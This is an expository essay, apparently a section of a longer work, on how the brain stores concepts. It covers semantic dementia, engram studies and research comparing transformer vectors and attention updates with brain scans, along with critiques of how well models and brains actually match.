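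One explanation is that the brain has separate systems for animals and for tools. Another is that concepts in different categories depend on different kinds of information. People know a hammer largely by how they hold and swing it, so damage to an area that represents hand movements should impair their knowledge of hammers more than their knowledge of zebras, even if the brain has no special area for tools.

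### The hub-and-spoke account

The hub-and-spoke account builds on the second explanation. Its spokes are areas of cortex that each hold one kind of information, such as an elephant's shape, its smell or the sound of its name. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobe, joins them. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* gives the example of a flute and a violin, which have few surface features in common. The hub can represent them with similar patterns of activity, so a person can apply what they learn about one to the other. Damage to a spoke should mainly affect the categories that rely on it, while damage to the hub should affect all categories.

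In *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010) tested both predictions in nine healthy people. A coil held against the head delivered one magnetic pulse per second for ten minutes to briefly disturb the cortex underneath. The participants named pictures and read numbers aloud before and after the stimulation.

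| Area stimulated | Living things | Objects people handle a lot | Objects people handle little | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anterior temporal lobe | slower | slower | slower | no clear change |
| Parietal area for hand actions | no clear change | slower | no clear change | no clear change |
| Back of the head (control) | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

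Other experiments support the first row. In *The role of the anterior temporal lobes*, stimulating either the left or the right temporal pole slowed people's judgements about synonyms but not about numbers. In *Mapping the Dynamic Network Interactions Underpinning Cognition*, nine out of ten people were slower with synonyms after stimulation on the left.

Pobric and colleagues conclude that their results rule out accounts with only a hub or only spokes, but nine people is a small sample for such a strong conclusion. They report that parietal stimulation had a significant effect on one of the two groups of man-made objects and not on the other, but they don't report that the two effects differed significantly. The effect also doesn't show that the stimulated area stores anything, just as blindness after the optic nerve is cut doesn't show that the nerve stores anything.

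### Several hubs or none

Semantic dementia is hard to explain with an account that has no hub. If a concept were only a set of links between sensory and motor areas, damage at the front of the temporal lobes shouldn't affect colours, sounds and the use of objects all at once. *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) quotes an early account of this kind by the neurologist Carl Wernicke, who in 1900 described the concept of a rose as a remembered touch linked to a remembered sight. The same difficulty faces the most strongly embodied of today's theories, which, according to *Concepts, Control, and Context*, make little distinction between perceiving or handling a thing and knowing about it.

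It is harder to rule out several hubs, or convergence zones, each joining some of the senses. The broad loss in semantic dementia seems to favour a single hub, but the disease spreads through a large region and could destroy several neighbouring zones together. *White matter network underlying semantic processing* notes that researchers still disagree about which part of the anterior temporal lobe is the hub. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite brain scans suggesting a gradual change across this lobe, from perceptual features at the back to more abstract concepts at the front. They also describe the region as part of a wider network, including the angular gyrus and the medial prefrontal cortex, that adapts the use of concepts to the situation.

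### A neural network with semantic dementia

Rogers and colleagues built a small neural network to find out why patients make the errors they do. Its visual layer models the areas of cortex that represent what things look like, and has units for features such as *is round*. Its verbal layer models language areas, and has units for names and statements such as "can fly" or "lives in Africa". The semantic layer between them models the anterior temporal lobe. Its units have no assigned meaning, and all signals between the visual and verbal layers pass through them.

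Connections run in both directions. At each step, a unit $i$ adds up the activations $a_j$ of the units that connect to it, multiplied by the weights $w_{ij}$ of the connections:

$$a_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j - 2\Big)$$

Subtracting 2 keeps a unit nearly inactive unless others excite it. The researchers show the network a canary by switching on the canary's visual units. Activity then passes back and forth between units until it stops changing, at which point the units for the canary's name and for "can fly" should be active. The researchers trained the network on 48 objects in six categories, adjusting the weights until the network could take an object's picture, name or description and produce the rest.

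The verbal layer could have a unit for "Paris is the capital of France". The knowledge would be in the weights that lead from the name "Paris" to that unit through the semantic layer, and the unit's activation would only be the network's answer.

To imitate the disease, Rogers and colleagues removed connections from the network at random. They compared its naming errors with those of 15 patients in 57 test sessions, and divided the sessions into four groups by severity. Removing 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of the connections gave about the same accuracy as in the four groups. The errors were also similar. As damage increased, both the patients and the network more often gave no name at all, or a general one such as "animal". Wrong names from the same domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, first became more common and then rarer. Names from the wrong domain, such as a tool's name for an animal, were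 rare throughout.

To illustrate how this happens with an invented example, suppose that each state of the semantic layer is a point in a plane, with the zebra at (4, 1), the horse at (4, −1) and the hammer at (−4, 0). The visual unit for legs is active if the first number is above 0, and the unit for stripes if the second is above 0.5. If damage moves the zebra's state down to (4, 0), the stripes disappear but the legs remain, because removing them would take a shift of at least 4 to the left. The visual layer now represents an animal with legs and no stripes, and its feedback pulls the state further down, towards the horse. If the state gets there, the network answers "horse", but if it stops halfway, no name is active enough and the network gives no answer. With still more damage, all the animals merge into one state that can produce only the features most of them share.

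As in the distributed memory that Hinton and colleagues described, every connection helps represent many objects, so no single connection stores the concept of a zebra. Removing connections at random makes similar concepts harder to tell apart instead of deleting them one by one. Some connections matter more than others, so the researchers repeated the damage 100 times at each level and averaged the results.

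Patients' drawings fit this explanation. Three patients could copy a picture while they looked at it, but made many more errors when they drew it from memory after counting to 15, or when they were given only the object's name. They often left out distinctive features, but almost never those that most animals or most man-made objects share. The features they wrongly added were mostly shared ones, such as four legs on a swan. A blocked route to an intact concept would explain the missing features, but not why the added ones come from typical members of the category.

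Concepts also fade gradually. When two severely affected patients had to pick the duck from a pair of pictures, they did worst if the other picture was a penguin, better if it was a goat and best if it was a trumpet. They had lost most of what distinguishes a duck from other birds, but not what distinguishes it from a musical instrument.

The most surprising prediction was that a damaged network would have more trouble deciding whether a pear is living or man-made than recognising it as a fruit, although patients usually find broad groups easier than narrow ones. This is because fruits are closer to man-made objects than to animals in the network, since they look more like small objects. When shown pictures of fruit, the most severely affected patients did no better than chance at choosing between living and man-made, but they sorted the pictures almost perfectly into the narrower group of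 fruit and vegetables. Results with written names were less clear, partly because few severely affected patients took that test.

The network left more features out of its "drawings" of man-made objects than of animals, but patients did not, so this prediction failed. Rogers and colleagues didn't vary how often each object appeared in the network's training, so the model accounts for the early loss of atypical concepts but not of rare ones. The match with patients doesn't show that the brain stores knowledge in connections, because the disease kills nerve cells along with their synapses, and removing units from the network's semantic layer would remove their connections too.

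### Whether memories lie in connections or in cells

With a language model, researchers can edit the weights and see whether an answer changes. The nearest equivalent in a living brain comes from mice. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, looked for the engram, the lasting physical change that stores a memory. The experiment had four steps:

1. Mice received electric shocks in a box. Nerve cells that were active at the time began to make a protein that lets light switch them on.
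2. Immediately afterwards, the researchers injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. This prevented the lasting increase in synaptic strength that normally follows learning.
3. When the mice later returned to the box, they did not show the usual fear.
4. When light switched on the labelled cells, the mice froze, as frightened mice do.

The memory therefore seemed to survive without the stronger synapses. Another study, *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, got a similar result for a memory that mice had forgotten naturally. Shining light on cells labelled when the mice were 17 days old made the mice freeze at 63 days old. Mice that had been in the same box without shocks did not freeze, so switching on labelled cells doesn't cause fear by itself.

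The result is harder to interpret because the experimenters had labelled the cells that were active during the shocks. By activating those cells, the light may supply information that the mouse's brain could no longer find by itself. Even so, the cells must have stayed connected to the fear response. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* adds that such stimulation also affects other cells nearby.

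*What is memory?* proposes that memories are stored in the pattern of connections between cells. Learning creates new connections among the labelled cells, and these can survive at ordinary strength when the drug prevents them from getting stronger. The box alone then can't activate the cells, but light can. In *Where is the engram*, Ryan therefore suggests that synaptic strength controls access to memories and that some memories people seem to have lost may still be there. There is less reason to hope for this in semantic dementia, since the disease destroys the cells that light would have to activate.

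In neural network terms, this proposal places memory in which connections exist, rather than in how large their weights are. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* defends the older view partly by pointing out that its supporters never claimed a memory is stored by a change at a single synapse, or by synaptic changes alone.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects both versions and proposes that molecules inside nerve cells store memories. According to *Cellular computation and cognition*, he argues that animals remember facts and quantities, such as distances, that links between events can't express. A knowledge base stores a number by writing it down, and Gallistel thinks cells must be able to do something similar. A second argument for storage inside cells is that most proteins at synapses have half-lives of only two to five days. But *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory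 storage?* notes that a memory could outlast its molecules if the cell keeps replacing them.

Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, review further evidence for storage inside cells. Some memories survive metamorphosis in insects, and some flatworms keep memories after growing a new head. Researchers have transferred simple memories from one animal to another in sea slugs and roundworms, possibly through RNA. They have also traced one learned association to single cells in the cerebellum. These findings are hard to explain if memories are stored only in synaptic strengths, but nobody has shown in detail how a cell would write a fact into a molecule and read it back. Mace and colleagues think that different memories, or the same memory at different times, may be stored in different ways.

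Language models weaken the most general form of Gallistel's argument, because their weights hold facts although no neuron contains a written record. This shows that connection strengths can store facts, but not that brains store them that way. Training also adjusts every weight to reduce errors, whereas the learning Gallistel criticises links events that happen close together.

The mouse's fear memory links one place with one unpleasant event, so it is not a concept. Someone with the concept of a zebra can recognise zebras they have never seen and infer that they eat grass. The study of infant memories also labelled cells in the hippocampus, which H.M. lost without losing his concepts. For a closer test, researchers could teach an animal a category from examples, label the cells active during that learning, block the strengthening of synapses, and then switch the cells on with light while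 the animal looked at new objects. If the animal sorted the objects correctly only when the light was on, the cells would have retained something much more like a concept.

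## Brain activity during stories, predicted from vectors and attention updates

Researchers can scan people's brains while they listen to a story, run the same words through a language model, and test which of the model's vectors best predict the scans. This is less direct than labelling the nerve cells behind a person's concept of Paris and switching them on with light, which nobody can do. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) compares how well hidden states and attention updates predict the scans. Its results seem relevant to Giunti and Garavaglia's conjecture that the cortex builds transformations from the words it is processing, but they are weaker evidence for it than the paper's wording suggests.

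### How an encoding model works

The scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag a few seconds behind the firing of nerve cells. In this study it took an image every 1.5 seconds, and the researchers averaged the signal within each of 1,000 areas of cortex. For each area and each listener, they fitted a regression to predict the signal from the words the person had just heard.

Each image covers about four words. The researchers gave those words to BERT, an early transformer, together with the previous 30 seconds of the story, and averaged BERT's vectors for the new words. An image that covered "Paris is the capital" would get one vector for all four words, so the method can't isolate the response to *Paris*. If $x_t$ is the vector for image $t$, the predicted signal is

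$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} c_k \cdot x_{t-k}$$

The sum goes back four images, or six seconds, to allow for the delay in blood flow. The numbers in $c_k$ are the regression coefficients.

When the regression uses all of BERT's layers at once, each image comes with 9,216 numbers. With four delays, that makes 36,864 coefficients, but a 13-minute story supplies only 534 images. A regression with so many coefficients could match any signal exactly, including noise. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients by minimising

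$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert c_k \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They fitted the coefficients on two-thirds of each story and used them to predict the remaining third. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual signal.

A brain area might also respond to how fast someone is speaking. To avoid crediting BERT with this, Kumar and colleagues included the number of words, the number and type of speech sounds, and silences as extra predictors during fitting, then left them out when predicting brain activity.

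Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because scans are noisy. The noise ceiling estimates the best possible score. Ideally, researchers would measure it by playing the same story to the same person again, but people listen differently the second time. Kumar and colleagues instead correlated each listener's signal with the average signal of everyone who heard the story. If that correlation is 0.30 and the model's is 0.15, the model reaches 50% of the ceiling. This ceiling covers only what listeners have in common, so it works less well where people's brains respond differently.

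### Hidden states and attention updates

Kumar and colleagues used existing scans of 63 people, of whom 45 had heard one story and 18 had heard two others. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. For every token, the researchers recorded the hidden states, which they call "embeddings", and the output of each head, which they call a "transformation". (They took the head's 64 numbers before the last multiplication that brings an attention update to the length of a hidden state, but this step adds no information.)

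Taken all together, the updates predicted language areas about as well as the hidden states did. Both did better than labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations in nine of the ten regions tested, and they generally did better than word vectors that ignore context. The two sets of predictions differed more when the researchers tested one layer at a time:

| | Hidden states | Attention updates |
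| --- | --- | --- |
| Best layer, averaged over language areas | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Variation in score from layer to layer | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Layers with the most unique information | late | early |

To measure unique information, the researchers calculated how well the updates predicted brain activity after accounting for what the hidden states predicted, then repeated the calculation with the two swapped.

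Part of this difference follows from the design of a transformer, so the earlier peak is not in itself a discovery about the brain. Hidden states accumulate the contributions of all earlier layers, so late ones predict a wide range of brain areas without showing at which stage the useful information arrived. An update contains only what its own layer has brought in from other words, so its score is a better indication of that stage.

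For each of 192 language areas, the researchers next measured the size of the regression's coefficients for each head, which gave every area a profile of 144 numbers. Two components explained 92% of the variation between these profiles. When the researchers shuffled the coefficients across heads within each layer, two components explained only 17%, so the pattern depends on how BERT's heads specialized during training. These percentages describe variation in the regression's coefficients, not the share of brain activity that BERT can explain.

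One of the two components correlated at 0.65 with how far back in the text a head attends. Heads that attend to recent words mattered more for predicting activity towards the back of the temporal lobe. Heads that attend further back, sometimes over several sentences, mattered more for prefrontal areas and the front of the left temporal lobe. Heads that contained more information about certain grammatical relations, such as direct objects, also tended to predict some areas better, but this link disappeared in a BERT with random weights. The main findings also held in GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, can't use later words to interpret earlier ones.

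### Outputs of a function, not the function

These results don't show that concepts are stored as functions, though the word "transformation" could give that impression. The small attention head with "capital" and "France" turned the query (1, 0) into (1.46, 0.81). The regression would receive only (1.46, 0.81), without the query, keys, values or trained matrices. A head that produced (1.46, 0.81) for every query would supply the same numbers for that word. Over a whole story the two heads would produce different outputs, but the regression would still relate a series of vectors to a series of scans.

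Hidden states and attention updates are both outputs of functions, so the study compares two kinds of activation. It shows that language areas carry information similar to what BERT's heads bring in from other words, but not which operation produces that information in the brain or what the brain stores between stories. Kumar and colleagues accept that the updates are not a mechanistic model of the cortex, and that a model can predict brain activity better than others without being a good model.

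Measures of how much each earlier word influences the processing of the current one come closer to the operation. Katlowitz and colleagues used this kind of measure when they found that attention in AI models correlates with the influence of earlier words on cells in the hippocampus. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, calculated how much each word contributes to a language model's next prediction and used these contributions to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. The contributions explained activity that sound and speaking rate could not. However, they outperformed the model's internal vectors in early auditory areas, where concepts are unlikely to be found.

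BERT and GPT-2 are also small and old. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) tested the hidden states of 14 open models and found that middle layers matched brain activity better than the last layer, and that models trained to follow instructions matched it better than models without this training. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found fairly similar scores at different depths and in different architectures. If almost any layer of almost any transformer matches brain activity about equally well, we can learn little about how the brain processes language from which layer scores best.

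### Predicting the brain in a language the regression hasn't met

Experiments with several languages give better evidence that the predictions are related to meaning. In *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) fitted encoding models to the brain activity of speakers of some languages, then used them without further fitting to predict the brain activity of people who spoke another language.

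This can work because a multilingual language model gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning. Suppose "Paris is the capital of France" has the vector (2, 1) and its French translation has (2.1, 0.9). If a regression fitted on English speakers has the coefficients (0.5, 2), it predicts a signal of 3 for the English sentence and 2.85 for the French one. Transfer succeeds only if the model gives the two sentences similar vectors and French speakers' language areas respond to the French sentence much as English speakers' areas respond to the English one.

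*Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes two experiments. The first used 20 language models and existing scans of people listening to a passage in one of 12 languages. The researchers fitted each regression on all but one language and tested it on the one left out. In the second, they tested regressions on new scans from speakers of nine other languages. Some of these regressions had been fitted on scans of English speakers reading isolated sentences, so they had to transfer from reading to listening as well as to a new language.

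The average correlation was about 0.23 when the regression was fitted and tested in the same language, and about 0.22 when it was fitted in one language and tested in another. The researchers found that word length and frequency couldn't account for the transfer, and found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. Transfer was best with the language models that gave translations the most similar vectors.

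But a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in the signal, and each language had just two or three participants. The regressions might also rely on something broader than the meanings of particular words, such as how abstract a passage is. The preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, states only that the shared component "appears to be related to a shared meaning space", though the published abstract is worded more confidently.

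Other studies support the idea that much is shared. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found that predictions of brain activity transferred between English, Chinese and French speakers who heard the same story. Language models trained on different languages also arrived at similar arrangements of vectors, especially in the middle layers. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that people who read stories in both English and Chinese represent meaning in largely the same way in each language, with finer differences. We would expect such differences if some concepts don't translate exactly.

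### When word order changes who did what

Most sentences in a story contain different words, so a model can predict much of the brain's response from the words alone. Neither the listeners nor the model have to distinguish a dog that bites a man from a man who bites a dog. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, wrote sentences for which this distinction matters. (James Fodor is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued for a language of thought.)

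The researchers started from six sentences, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and varied them to make 108 sentences in six groups of 18. Some changes replaced a word, as in "The cameraman sold the equipment to the director", and others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read every sentence four times in a powerful scanner. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had scanned 39 people and excluded nine for moving their heads or failing too many attention checks.

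Fodor and colleagues compared similarities instead of fitting an encoding model. For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two vectors were, then correlated these measures across all pairs. This method doesn't require fitting coefficients, and it also works for models that represent a sentence as a graph.

Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain, and the differences between models were fairly small. The 918 pairs from within the same group were a harder test because they share many words. The table shows the results for these pairs in the brain's language areas and for similarity ratings from 502 online participants.

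| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of concepts and their relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

An average of word vectors is the same for the original sentence and the one in which the director brings the cameraman. The brain's patterns for such pairs were relatively different, which made the correlation negative. Transformers had the same problem to a lesser degree. The last model has separate vectors for the person acting, the thing acted on and other roles, so it binds words to roles much as a tensor product does.

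Newer transformers did no better. In Llama 3, the correlation was negative from layer 4 onwards. It was slightly positive in layers 2 and 3, but the vectors in those layers seemed to depend largely on how long the sentences were and how they looked on the screen.

Despite these results, language models may still be able to tell who did what. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. The model with a vector for each role also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. A vector can contain information about roles that barely affects its overall similarity to other vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but a later layer could use the third number to distinguish them perfectly. The study therefore shows that transformers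 and brains organise these sentences differently, with roles accounting for more of the difference between patterns in the brain than between vectors in the transformers.

The online ratings weaken even this conclusion. They agreed well with one another, but their correlation with brain activity was close to zero. If the brain's patterns mainly reflected what the sentences mean, people's judgements of meaning should have matched them better. All the correlations with brain activity were also very small, and the graph model's was highest in the visual cortex. Fodor and colleagues got the same ranking of models after they controlled for visual similarity, which makes it less likely that the ranking comes only from how the sentences look.

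*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) helps to explain why encoding models do well with stories. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues changed the sentences they gave a language model but kept the brain scans of people who had read the originals. The match between model and brain depended mainly on the words' meanings. People can often do without word order too, and usually understand "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle. The advantage of BERT's vectors over word vectors without context may therefore come largely from words such as "bank", whose meaning depends on their neighbours, and less from roles.

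Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, so attention updates might not fail in the same way as whole-sentence vectors. Repeating the comparison with a current model's updates would test Kumar and colleagues' approach on sentences where relations between words matter most.

### Good predictions without a shared mechanism

A widely cited 2021 study reported that transformers could predict nearly all the predictable brain activity in response to sentences. It also found that the models best at predicting the next word matched the brain best, which suggested that brains and language models work on similar principles. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues objected in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) that such conclusions depend on what kind of brain activity the models predict. The same team examined three widely used datasets, including those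 from the 2021 study, in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (2026).

One problem was that the 2021 study had assigned brain images to the fitting and test sets at random, which put many test images next to images used for fitting. Brain scans change slowly, so neighbouring images are alike. If the signal is 3 at one moment and 5 three seconds later, 4 is a good guess for the moment between, whatever the person was reading. A model with no information about language, only about which images were close in time, could reproduce two of the study's main results. Those results disappeared when the team tested on unbroken stretches of data.

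The other problem was that simple properties of the text, such as a word's position in a passage and the number of words per image, predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did on these datasets. These properties also fully accounted for the success of models with random weights. An untrained transformer has learned nothing about what words mean, but its hidden states still change with a word's position, and brain activity may rise at the start of a passage and fall towards the end. A regression can therefore predict brain activity from the hidden states without using the meaning of the words.

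Samuel Nastase, senior author of the study by Kumar and colleagues, reviewed an earlier version of this critique in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that the errors were real, but warned against dismissing encoding models because of them. Most of the studies he checked had tested on unbroken stretches or on entirely new stories, though he noted that he had picked studies he knew. The three datasets had only ten, five and five participants, and most of their material was simpler than ordinary stories. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) had found the link with next-word prediction in about 100 people. Nastase has an interest in the outcome, but he defends the predictions themselves convincingly. Kumar and colleagues had used unbroken stretches and controlled for the number of words. Neighbouring images also can't easily explain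 the transfer between languages that De Varda and colleagues found, because they tested the regression on different people.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) gives further evidence that the match isn't only an artefact. It found correlations with brain activity only for models trained on human language, and these correlations remained when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions. This makes it less likely that they result merely from fitting a regression with thousands of inputs.

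A real match can still arise without a shared mechanism. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes one explanation, that brains and models learn similar general representations because they learn from similar language. Both would then treat Paris as more like Rome than like a spoon, as word2vec does even though it has no attention heads. A high score also doesn't identify which part of a model's vector produced it. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) traces the match to a few directions, so a regression may ignore most of what a model represents.

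Choosing the model with the highest score doesn't solve this either. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this practice on 20 vision models and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers produced artificial judgements from one model at a time, fitted all 20 models to them, and checked whether the model that had produced them scored highest. It didn't always, even though the right model was among the candidates. For the brain, there is no reason to think that any existing language model is the right one.

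The defenders' strongest reply is an experiment reported in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026). Researchers trained versions of BERT to predict brain activity badly while preserving their ability to predict words. These models became worse at other language tasks. Some of the information that helps predict brain activity therefore also helps BERT use language. But the researchers changed only BERT, so the experiment can't show that the brain needs the same information or produces it with anything like attention.
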